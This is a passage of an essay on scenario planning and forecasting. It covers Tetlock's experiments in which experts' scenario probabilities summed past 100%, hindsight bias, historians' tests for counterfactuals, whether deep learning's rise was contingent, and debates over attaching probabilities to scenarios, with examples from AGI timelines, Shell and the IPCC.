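0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

The four branches together get 44%, and the branch without a slowdown gets 56%. These add up to 100%, so checking the total would not reveal a problem.

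### Canada at 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and comparing them with what happened. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes were usually better forecasters, except in scenario exercises.

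To test consultants' claim that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident, Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. They estimated the probability of each outcome before and after. According to economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

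Thinking about the scenarios made every outcome seem more likely, so the problem was not one especially persuasive scenario. According to LeCompte's review of the book, the effect was larger for experts than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for educated professionals judging a subject outside their own. It was also larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd possibilities, which usually didn't help them but did here.

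Knowledge made Tetlock's experts more vulnerable but Fox and Clemen's participants less so, possibly because it helps in one task and hurts in the other. Someone who knows Canadian politics has good reasons to give some outcomes a much larger share of the probability than others. But that person can also fill each scenario with believable politicians, grievances and court cases, which makes it seem more likely when judged alone. Writers of AI scenarios are more like the specialist foxes than the students with the fault tree, and their branches nearly always describe change.

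Caplan also reports that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the totals, since 158% would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada. Any method that makes people expect more change will look bad in a period when little changes, and two exercises are too few to show how it performs when more does. Canada also came closer to breaking up than the outcome suggests, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point.

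Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same problem when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They asked the experts how likely peaceful and more violent endings had been at different points in the crisis. Experts who first broke the violent endings down into narrower possibilities, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and conventional or nuclear war, thought violence had been more likely than the other experts did. As in the Canadian exercise, the probabilities added up to more than 100%, and foxes had more trouble keeping the totals down.

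Hedgehogs, the experts who were strongly committed to a theory and disliked leaving questions open, tended at first to reject the idea that the crisis could easily have ended differently. Imagining alternatives can correct this overconfidence. LeCompte notes that some of Tetlock's exercises made both foxes and hedgehogs remember more accurately how unsure they had once been. But Tetlock and Lebow concluded that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them.

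### Bringing a total back to 100%

Suppose a forecaster defines what would count as a slowdown in AI progress, then gives a 20% chance that one happens before 2030 and an 80% chance that it doesn't. Asked later about four possible main causes, the same person gives 14% to a shortage of electricity and 7% each to a war that cuts off chip supplies, a collapse in investment, and training methods that stop working. The causes total 35%, so the probabilities of all the futures total 115%.

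Each future can have only one main cause, so the four probabilities shouldn't add up to more than the probability of a slowdown. If the forecaster counted every cause rather than only the main one, a total of 35% could be consistent with a 20% chance of a slowdown, because a future in which a war also frightened investors would count under both causes.

The obvious fix is to rescale, or multiply a set of probabilities by the same number so that they add up to the right total. But the forecaster first has to decide which probabilities to change.

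| Future | Original answer | Keep 20% for a slowdown | Rescale everything | Keep the four causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown: electricity | 14% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Slowdown: war | 7% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Slowdown: investment | 7% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Slowdown: training methods | 7% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| No slowdown | 80% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Total | 115% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three repairs bring the total to 100%, but the chance of a slowdown is 20%, 30% or 35%, depending on the repair. When Tetlock's experts learned they had made the same kind of error, hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they gave before the exercise, much like the forecaster who keeps the 20%. Foxes tended to keep the proportions from the exercise, which is closer to rescaling everything.

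Which habit is right depends on whether the list included anything the forecaster had overlooked at the start. If they hadn't thought about electricity when they said 20%, they have a good reason to raise that figure. If they had already considered all four causes, they learned nothing new from the list and should lower the causes' probabilities instead.

Rescaling also keeps any error in the proportions. If the forecaster gave electricity twice the probability of war only because they had just read an article about power stations, electricity will still have about twice the probability after rescaling. Rescaling also changes nothing when the total is already 100%, as it was for the students who barely noticed that the ignition system had been left out.

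### Two further checks

The forecaster's list leaves out slowdowns with a fifth cause. A residual branch, which covers every future not described, would include them. Here it would be "progress slows for some other main reason". If the forecaster gives it 5%, the probability of a slowdown rises to 40% and the total to 120%, which makes the inconsistency easier to see.

But people also tend to give the residual branch too little probability, as the fault trees showed. A list written in 2019 of reasons why air travel might collapse in 2020 could have included a recession, terrorism and expensive fuel, leaving the pandemic under "other". Vividness would have been no guide to that branch's probability, because the branch had no story. Forecasters can estimate the residual branch first, before they have written stories for the others. They can also check how often earlier lists of the same kind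 left out what eventually happened.

Another check is to divide the same futures in a different way. The forecaster could ask whether AI progress before 2030 will speed up, stay at about the same pace or slow down, rather than asking about causes. A slowdown is now one of three possibilities, whereas it filled four of the five rows in the table. Someone who gave every possibility equal probability would put a slowdown at 33% with this division and 80% with the table's.

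If the forecaster now answers 25%, they have three estimates for the same event: 20%, 25% and 35%. Their answer varies by as much as 15 percentage points depending on how the question is asked, and they can't assume the middle estimate is correct. Reporting "20% to 35%" would be more honest than reporting one of the figures to a decimal place. Even if the estimates agreed closely, they could all be wrong, because a forecaster who is too impressed by recent AI systems may underrate the chance of a slowdown however they divide the futures.

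### One storyline or many

The baseball experiment showed that adding a plausible branch can correct the probability people give to one future. But Tetlock's results show that the combined probability of the described futures can still be too high, especially when someone judges each separately.

Which branches a writer adds may matter as much as how many. Imagine a scenario with four branches for 2028: an American company builds AGI, a Chinese company builds it, the two countries build it together, or nobody builds it that year. Three of the four branches end with AGI in 2028, so a reader who knows little about the subject may come to think that date is about 75% likely, even though the scenario looks more open-minded than a single story. The fourth branch has to cover AGI arriving in 2029, in 2045 or never. A single American storyline would leave out the Chinese and joint projects, but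 it wouldn't make 2028 look like the outcome of three separate futures.

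## How do historians judge what could have gone differently?

A writer who adds a branch to a scenario claims that events could go either way at that point. Historians make the same kind of claim about the past when they call a war avoidable or say that a revolution would have happened without its leader. They have argued for decades about how to tell serious claims of this kind from idle ones.

### What makes an outcome contingent

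An outcome is contingent if small changes in earlier events would have altered it. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats this as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is.

An event can have causes without being inevitable. It is contingent if slightly different starting conditions would have led to a different outcome, even when chance plays no part. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, but a marble released above the ridge of a roof ends up on one side or the other depending on exactly where it starts. Both marbles obey the same physical laws, but only the second marble's resting place is contingent.

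How contingent an outcome is also depends on how someone describes it. The marble in the bowl will reach the bottom, but its route and arrival time depend on where it started. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, reports Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker's argument that better weather or different decisions could have let the Spanish Armada land an army in England in 1588, and that this army would almost certainly have conquered the country. But the next Spanish king was far less capable and his empire was already overextended, so they think England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule. If they are right, the Armada could easily have succeeded, but England would probably still have been independent a few decades later. A scenario writer can likewise believe that AGI will arrive on almost any course of events, but that it could arrive in many different years and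 be built by many different companies.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected different results. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separated two ideas in that thought experiment. The first is unpredictability, which means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, for example because mutations are random. The second is causal dependence, which means that the outcome depends on which past came before it, because a species can only evolve from what its ancestors passed on. These ideas are in tension, since random mutations make the future depend less on the past and inherited constraints make it depend more.

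A good place for a branch is one where the outcome is uncertain and a lot depends on it. The coin toss before a football match is unpredictable, but hardly anything in world politics depends on it. A great deal depends on where the world's chip factories are, but everyone knows where they will be next month.

### Why known endings look inevitable

Historians know how things turned out, which makes it harder for them to see what else could have happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this effect. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes "in the light of the information appearing in the passage".

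One group was not told the outcome. Each of the other four read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, so three of them had false information. The table gives the averages for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome of the war | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
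| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All five groups judged from the same passage. If the extra sentence had made no difference, the last column would add up to about 100%, as the column before it does, but it adds up to 170%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more probable in every comparison, by an average of 11 percentage points.

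The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses seemed highly relevant to students who believed the British had won, and much less relevant to those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

People can't easily set aside their knowledge of an outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave it a probability about 9 percentage points higher than uninformed students did. A third group, asked to guess what uninformed students had said, overestimated by about as much. In a separate study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their predictions, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

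Four groups with incompatible endings each found their own ending supported by the same twelve facts. Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind, as when someone hears that the Gurkhas won and learns something about mountain warfare, but that can't explain why all four groups found such support.

FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered 2025 study that concluded the original result had low replicability. The effect is famous, but these mixed results make its size less certain.

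Fischhoff thought that people fit the ending of an event into everything else they know about it so quickly that they don't notice. He also suggested that they might reason backwards from the ending, which hides the points where events could have gone another way, just as solving a maze from the exit hides the places where someone entering it could get lost. Scholars may do the same. Lebow complains that several theorists of international relations later presented the peaceful end of the Cold War as a nearly inevitable consequence of their theories, none of which had predicted it.

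In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose one remedy, which is for historians to state what they expect to find in closed archives and how confident they are, then check when the files open. Many historians already make such guesses without saying so. At least one concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt had effectively settled the question of Britain's First World War debts to the United States in 1940. Documents found later show that the debts caused friction for decades afterward, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

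### Tests for a serious counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Archives can't directly confirm counterfactuals, so scholars have looked for other ways to judge them. Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996).

| Test | What a good counterfactual needs |
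|---|---|
| Clarity | An exact statement of what changes and what follows |
| Logical consistency | A change that does not undermine the later steps |
| Historical consistency | As few alterations to known facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Steps that agree with well-supported theories |
| Statistical consistency | Steps that agree with known statistical patterns |
| Projectability | Implications that new evidence could support or refute |

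Logical consistency is easy to violate by accident. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because someone would have developed the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too.

Historical consistency, often called the minimal-rewrite rule, applies to the size of the change a historian imagines, not the size of its effects. Pascal joked that a different nose on Cleopatra would have changed the history of Rome, and the historian Niall Ferguson scorned such trivial causes. Lebow replies that small causes often have large effects. He objects to the nose example because it is arbitrary, since nothing in the circumstances suggests how her nose could have been different.

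Lebow is sceptical about the tests that rely on theory, because scholars of world politics agree on almost no theories. He also requires historians to trace the other consequences of a change. For example, had Richard Nixon won the close election of 1960, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 instead of blockading the island. But a Nixon that hawkish would probably also have sent American forces to support the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

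Ferguson set a much stricter rule in *Virtual History* (1997). He argued that historians should examine only the alternatives that evidence shows people considered at the time. Times Higher Education's *The virtual past master* calls this the "one inviolable rule". Ferguson wanted to recover the past as it looked to the people living in it, who saw several possible futures.

### Two forks in the summer of 1914

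The outbreak of the First World War shows how these tests can give conflicting results. On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. An accomplice had tried and failed to kill him earlier that day. In Lebow's account, Princip was lamenting the failure when the archduke's car stopped in front of him because the procession's lead cars had taken a wrong turn and had to back up.

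A historian might ask what would have happened if the procession had kept to its route and the archduke had gone home alive. How much this small change would have mattered depends on the claim being judged. It is hard to see how a general war would have begun that summer without the shooting, because Austria-Hungary, with Germany's encouragement, used the murder as its pretext for war with Serbia.

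The claim that no such war would ever have begun is much weaker. The German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, thought a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chances of winning it were falling every year, so a later crisis might also have started one. But Europe had just come through two Balkan wars without a general war, so a later crisis might have passed too. Historians still disagree about whether a general war could have been avoided altogether, although its date was highly contingent.

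Niall Ferguson's rule is that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and left a written record of. This would rule out asking what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand's driver had taken a different street in Sarajevo, because nobody in 1914 was weighing up that choice. As Lebow points out, the rule excludes accidents, illnesses, storms and impulsive decisions, which are the most believable ways for history to have gone differently. It also favours people who wrote down what they were considering.

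In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson explored a fork in which Britain stays out of the First World War. This easily passes his own rule, since the British cabinet was divided until the last days. But he also suggested that continental Europe could then have become something "not wholly unlike the European Union we know today". For that to happen, Germany would have had to defeat France and then Russia, organise the continent in a way that benefited its neighbours, win their consent, want no more territory and become a liberal country. Lebow finds no chain of argument connecting these steps.

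Ferguson's rule can show that a choice was open, but it doesn't limit how far a writer then speculates about the consequences. A cabinet decision that passes the rule supports a fantasy, while a wrong turn supports a strong claim about the short term even though it fails the rule.

### Parlour games and wishful thinking

Many historians would reject both forks. E. H. Carr, in *What Is History?* (1961), dismissed speculation about what might have been as a parlour game. He noticed that people speculated about the Russian Revolution, whose results they disliked, but not about the Norman Conquest. Richard Evans developed this charge of wishful thinking in *Altered Pasts* (2014). According to Prospect's review, *Altered Pasts by Richard J Evans*, his main target was the work of Ferguson and other mostly right-wing historians, and he argued that counterfactuals usually reveal more about their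 authors' beliefs than about the past.

Evans was more tolerant of speculation about a change's immediate effects than of long alternative histories. He objected that long histories leave out the further accidents that would have intervened. Writers who set out to show that history was not inevitable change one event and then treat everything after it as inevitable.

The usual reply to Carr is that historians can't do without counterfactuals. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, Ben-Menahem argues that counterfactuals are part of what it means to say that an event or a person made a difference. Anyone who writes that the assassination caused the war implies that without it, other things being equal, the war would not have started when it did. Lebow points out that Carr himself relies on a counterfactual when he claims that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution,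 which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

This reply justifies the short counterfactuals implied by ordinary causal claims, but not an eighty-year history of a world without the First World War. *Different corners* (2014), a reader's letter in Times Higher Education, rightly argues that bad examples don't discredit the whole method, but Evans's complaint about distance doesn't depend on bad examples. Lebow illustrates the problem of distance with a deliberately far-fetched story in which Mozart lives to 65, his later style holds back romanticism, nationalism stays mild and the world wars never happen. Even if each of the story's five steps had a 50% chance, the whole story would have a 3% chance.

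Lebow concludes that that figure doesn't make our own history inevitable, because a world in which Mozart lived longer could well have turned out very different from ours, in ways nobody can specify. He therefore asks writers to state whether they mean one particular alternative world, a group of worlds that share a feature, or any world except the real one.

Wishful thinking is harder to remove. Lebow notes that people in London and Washington usually consider the Allied victory of 1918 a good thing because they compare it with German domination of Europe. For Polish Jews, the relevant comparison is a Europe that almost certainly would have had no Hitler. Both comparisons are legitimate, and which one comes to mind depends on a person's interests. AI scenarios have the same problem when a writer who favours regulation makes a new law the turning point that leads to the good ending.

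### Writing the other possibilities into the story

The literary scholars Gary Saul Morson and Michael André Bernstein developed their ideas together, and in 1994 each published a book on how storytellers can counter hindsight, Morson's *Narrative and Freedom* and Bernstein's *Foregone Conclusions*. Both objected to foreshadowing, in which a narrator uses a present event as a sign of an ending that the characters can't know. Bernstein was especially critical of histories and novels that judge Austrian Jews as if they should have seen the Holocaust coming.

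Their alternative was sideshadowing, which means narrating what might have happened alongside what did. A historian who uses foreshadowing might write that as the archduke's car turned off the quay, Europe had five weeks of peace left. One who uses sideshadowing might write that nobody had told the driver about a change of route, and that if he had gone straight on, Princip would have had no shot and the newspapers would have reported a failed bombing. The second version has the same facts and ending, but it lets the reader see that the car might not have turned.

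Sideshadowing shows that an alternative was possible, but not how probable it was. Lebow describes using such counterfactuals against hindsight bias as using one mental bias to reduce another, because vivid alternatives seem more likely than they are. This can overcorrect, as it did with the experts on the Cuban missile crisis whose probabilities added up to more than 100%.

### Was deep learning bound to win?

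AI's own past is a good place to try these tools because its outcome now looks inevitable. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the essential ideas, including backpropagation, the method a network uses to adjust itself in response to its errors. But ordinary processors were poor at the enormous numbers of simple parallel calculations that networks need.

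Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at this. Hooker compares two results. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a paper published a year later reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Deep learning succeeded when it did partly because millions of people had bought computer games, so its success depended on a particular past in Beatty's sense.

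The evidence for inevitability is that different people keep making the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In AI, several researchers worked out backpropagation separately between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the winter of 2013–14, a team in Amsterdam and another in London published essentially the same new kind of generative network within a month of each other. A network called AlexNet made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, but a Swiss group had already won smaller contests with similar networks on graphics chips. Without AlexNet, somebody else would probably have had the breakthrough within a year or two.

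These two bodies of evidence concern different conditions, so they need not conflict. Simultaneous discovery suggests that the outcome doesn't depend on who does the research, but it can't show whether the outcome depends on hardware, because all the teams had the same chips. Kidd (2015) examines a definition on which a scientific result is inevitable if any other rigorous and properly resourced investigation would have reached it. He points out that contingency can enter through the standards for what counts as properly resourced. For example, a laboratory that was properly resourced by the standards of 1990 couldn't have trained AlexNet.

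Removing video games from history is a large change with uncertain consequences. Film studios, oil companies and weather forecasters also wanted fast parallel computing, so similar chips would probably have appeared eventually. Deep learning would then have succeeded later, though nobody knows whether the delay would have been five years or twenty-five. Hindsight also hides part of the evidence for Hooker's view. People tell the story of neural networks because the networks succeeded after decades of failure, so they wouldn't tell a similar story about an equally good idea that never got suitable hardware.

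### When nobody knows the ending

Scenario writers have an easier job than historians in one way, because they start without an ending. Fischhoff's 1975 paper mentions a series of experiments in which he found that thinking of an event as past rather than future didn't change how likely people thought its possible outcomes were. So the bias comes from knowing the ending, and a scenario gives readers one. Once they know that the story ends with AGI in 2027, they may go back over its data centres and chip exports, as Fischhoff's students did with the British officers, and conclude that these facts had made the ending likely all along.

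The minimal-rewrite rule is the hardest test to apply to AI scenarios. Historians can count how many known facts a counterfactual changes, but there are no known facts about 2028. In practice, writers compare other storylines with the one they finished first. The *AI 2027* team wrote its race ending first, so the slowdown reads as a departure from the normal course. If the team had written the slowdown first, the race might have looked like the departure. Writers can draft the storylines in a different order and see whether their opinion of each one changes.

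Ferguson's rule has the same strengths and weaknesses when applied to AI scenarios. A fork is better founded if the writer can document that officials or companies are already considering both options. But a scenario that followed the rule strictly would include only deliberate decisions, leaving out accidents like the wrong turn in Sarajevo.

The standards of clarity and logical consistency apply unchanged to AI scenarios, as does Lebow's advice to ask whether later events would return history to its old course. If the American company in *AI 2027* paused but its Chinese rival didn't, the rival might build superintelligence instead, as little as two months later. A writer who wants the pause to matter more than that has to explain why the rival would stop too.

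## Should scenario planners attach probabilities to their futures?

Armies, companies and governments have planned with sets of scenarios since the 1950s. Many scenario writers refuse on principle to say how probable each future is, a practice that goes back to the method's origins in military and oil planning.

### From nuclear war to oil

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might begin. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that these scenarios convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that his scenarios were hypothetical, so he saw no need to give them probabilities.

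Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell later asked Kahn whether the method could work for business. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team gave none, because Wack thought numbers would make the scenarios look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Wilson eventually adopted Wack's approach, and consultants who had worked with the two men spread it. Wilson and Wack also moved from Kahn's sequences of events to descriptions of the world at a future date.

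Wack's first experiment, at Shell's French company, produced four futures by varying how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. He recalled in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that these futures were little help because they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers reacted in the same way to a worldwide set of scenarios. They could see that demand for oil might be high or low, but not what to do about it.

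His team then studied what the oil-producing countries wanted. In every scenario, Iran's reserves would eventually shrink relative to its production, which gave it a strong reason to stop expanding output and raise prices instead. Wack called developments like this "predetermined elements" and compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which lets people predict that the river will rise downstream days later.

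Wack rejected probabilities, but he called some outcomes predetermined, which amounts to giving them a probability close to 100%. He also concluded that many outcomes were impossible. He declined to put numbers on anything in between.

According to Shell (2013), its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" when the oil crisis came in 1973. The introduction to Wack's article makes a slightly weaker claim, that they had prepared for the crisis but not for its timing. Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. The most famous success in scenario planning is therefore one company's experience of one crisis, told largely by the company and its former planners. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies whose scenarios missed the next crisis have less reason to publish a history of them. A profile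 of Wack in strategy+business notes that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into decisions.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The standard method still produces four futures from two uncertainties. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. Planners choose an issue, list the forces that affect it, and group these into diagrams of cause and effect, each leading to one outcome. For each outcome, they describe the two most extreme versions they still find plausible. They rank the groups by uncertainty and impact, use the top two as the axes of a grid, describe each of the four squares, and write a story for each.

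A government planning for AI might base its scenarios on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, gives a good reason to combine these two factors in each scenario. Someone might generally prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but want it sooner if it turns out to be easy to make safe.

The grid covers only the two chosen factors. A war over Taiwan that ranked third will appear only if a writer happens to include it in a story. Because the grid uses only the extremes of each factor, it also leaves out middle cases, such as AGI in ten years.

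A grid can also hide large differences in probability. Suppose the planners think there is an 80% chance that AGI takes about 20 years, a 20% chance that it takes about five, and an 80% chance that safety is hard, whatever the date.

| | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is hard | 64% | 16% |
| Safety is easy | 16% | 4% |

Without the numbers, this grid looks the same as one in which every future has a 25% chance. Many readers will probably treat it that way, because people have a strong tendency to divide probability equally among the items in a list.

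### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. The planner lists the factors and the possible states of each, forms every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones.

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | By 2030; 2031 to 2045; later or never |
| Leading AI developer | A company; a government |
| Advanced chips | Plentiful; scarce |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If the planner decides that AGI can't arrive by 2030 when chips are scarce, that rules out two of them. If the planner also decides that a government would take over AI development in a shortage, a company can't be in the lead when chips are scarce. That rules out two more and leaves eight.

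Planners check pairs of states because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 factors with 47 states in total, which makes 15,116,544 possible futures but only about a thousand pairs. The researchers surveyed experts about each factor and used software to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis notes that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do.

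Checking states in pairs can miss a conflict among three of them. A country might be able to fund any two of three large programmes but not all three, so every pair would pass. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) observe in *Polyscene* that the method also produces end states without the events that lead to them. A reader learns what the world looks like in 2035 but not which decision in 2028 led to it, so there is nowhere to place a branch.

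Most combinations that planners call "inconsistent" are only unlikely. For example, a government might well leave a company in charge during a chip shortage. When planners delete that combination, they make an unstated probability judgement, and the combinations they keep then look equally plausible, whether each has a 2% or a 40% chance.

### Why many planners refuse

The most common objection to probabilities is that once managers know which scenario is the most likely, they plan for that one and forget the others, although the least likely future may be the most dangerous. Some planners therefore ask clients to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. But this also assigns probabilities, and odd ones, because each scenario's probability falls whenever someone adds another.

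A deeper objection is that nobody has a basis for the numbers, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to count and nobody can list everything that might happen. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that surprises come from what people don't know, so a probability based on present knowledge draws attention away from possible surprises. They add that an "other" category doesn't help much, because people can still be surprised by whatever is in it. That is true, but the category at least keeps the probabilities of the described futures from adding up to 100%.

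Millett also reports the argument that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. This seems to me a better reason to ask for the numbers than to avoid them. If one team member privately gives a scenario 5% and another gives it 60%, they still disagree widely even though both call it plausible.

### Why others want the numbers

Millett argues for probabilities mainly because people assign them anyway. In more than 100 projects, he saw teams and executives favour the scenarios they found most interesting, which usually reflected their company's culture or their own hopes. Asking them for probabilities made them explain their reasoning and look at likely futures they would have preferred to ignore. His evidence is his own experience, much of it with a probability-based method he worked on and used with clients.

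Planners also have to divide limited resources. Suppose a protective measure costs C and prevents a loss of L in one particular future. On average it pays for itself if that future's probability P is high enough:

P × L > C, or P > C / L

A measure that costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 10%. Planners whose estimates range from 15% to 50% can buy it without settling their disagreement. If their estimates range from 2% to 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, and leaving out the numbers would hide it. Rough probabilities are therefore often enough, which weakens the objection that precise ones have no basis.

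Planners don't need probabilities if their plan works in every scenario. But Convergence Analysis expects most AI strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

Millett recommends probabilities for organisations that have the time and already trust quantitative methods. A planner can use this advice to judge whether people will accept the numbers, but not whether the numbers will be any good. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) question the sharp division between plausibility and probability that has long split the field, though they call their conclusions tentative.

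### Calculating probabilities from cross-impacts

Some planners have used probabilities from the start. Two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised cross-impact analysis, which estimates how one event would change the probability of others. In the version Millett used at the research institute Battelle, experts chose up to 24 factors, gave each factor's possible states starting probabilities, and estimated how each state would affect the others. Software then adjusted the probabilities until each state either occurred or didn't, and ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up.

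The French school of scenario planning, known as *la prospective*, mainly aims to help organisations choose and build a future they want. But Michel Godet, its best-known figure, also developed a cross-impact method for calculating the probability of each future. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and then its probability if another event does or doesn't happen, but their answers usually conflict.

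For example, an expert might give a 50% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and a 40% chance of a law that requires AI companies to have a licence. The same expert gives the law a 70% chance if there is an accident and 30% if there isn't. Those last two answers imply that the law's overall probability is:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

The expert said 40%, so at least one answer has to change. Godet's method assigns the four possible futures probabilities that add up to 100% and stay as close as possible to the expert's answers. The table shows two of the many consistent sets.

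| Future | If the law's probability rises to 50% | If the law's chance without an accident falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and law | 35% | 35% |
| Accident, no law | 15% | 15% |
| Law, no accident | 15% | 5% |
| Neither | 35% | 45% |

Six events give 2⁶ = 64 possible futures, and planners write stories for some of the most probable. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the method rules out totals like the 158% that Tetlock's experts gave for Canada. But the method can't show that the expert was right about accidents, and it leaves out events that nobody listed.

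### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Climate models using these scenarios projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers couldn't judge the danger from a range alone, and that if the experts didn't estimate probabilities, everyone else would guess. Treating the scenarios as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. If warming were the product of emissions and the climate's sensitivity, and each were equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the nine combinations would give results from 1 to 9, but only three would be above 5, the middle of the range.

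Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on choices that people will make only once. They feared that probabilities would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion. Their point about choices is strong, because a government deciding on a carbon tax shouldn't treat its own decision as a matter of chance. It could still use conditional probabilities, such as the chance of high emissions if it doesn't introduce the tax.

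About a decade later, researchers produced four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. It came from the upper end of published scenarios with no climate policy, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without new policies.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this label in *Nature* in 2020. They noted that RCP8.5 would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that existing policies were leading to roughly 3°C of warming, far less than RCP8.5 would cause. Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had closely matched RCP8.5 and that it remained useful for studying the period up to 2050. Both sides could be right, since a pathway can match the first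 15 years and still be a poor guide to 2100.

The IPCC's 2021 report said the likelihood of emissions reaching RCP8.5 levels was low, though it gave no probabilities for individual scenarios. The highest pathway designed for CMIP7, the next generation of climate-model experiments, has lower emissions than RCP8.5.

Schneider seems to have been right that users would guess the probabilities. RCP8.5 became a favourite without anyone giving it a high probability, so leaving out numbers doesn't prevent the problem planners fear numbers will cause. A probability estimated in 2011 might also have been too high, because coal use was growing quickly then. But later researchers could have revised that estimate more easily than the label "business as usual", which sounded like a fact.

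### Asking for surprises

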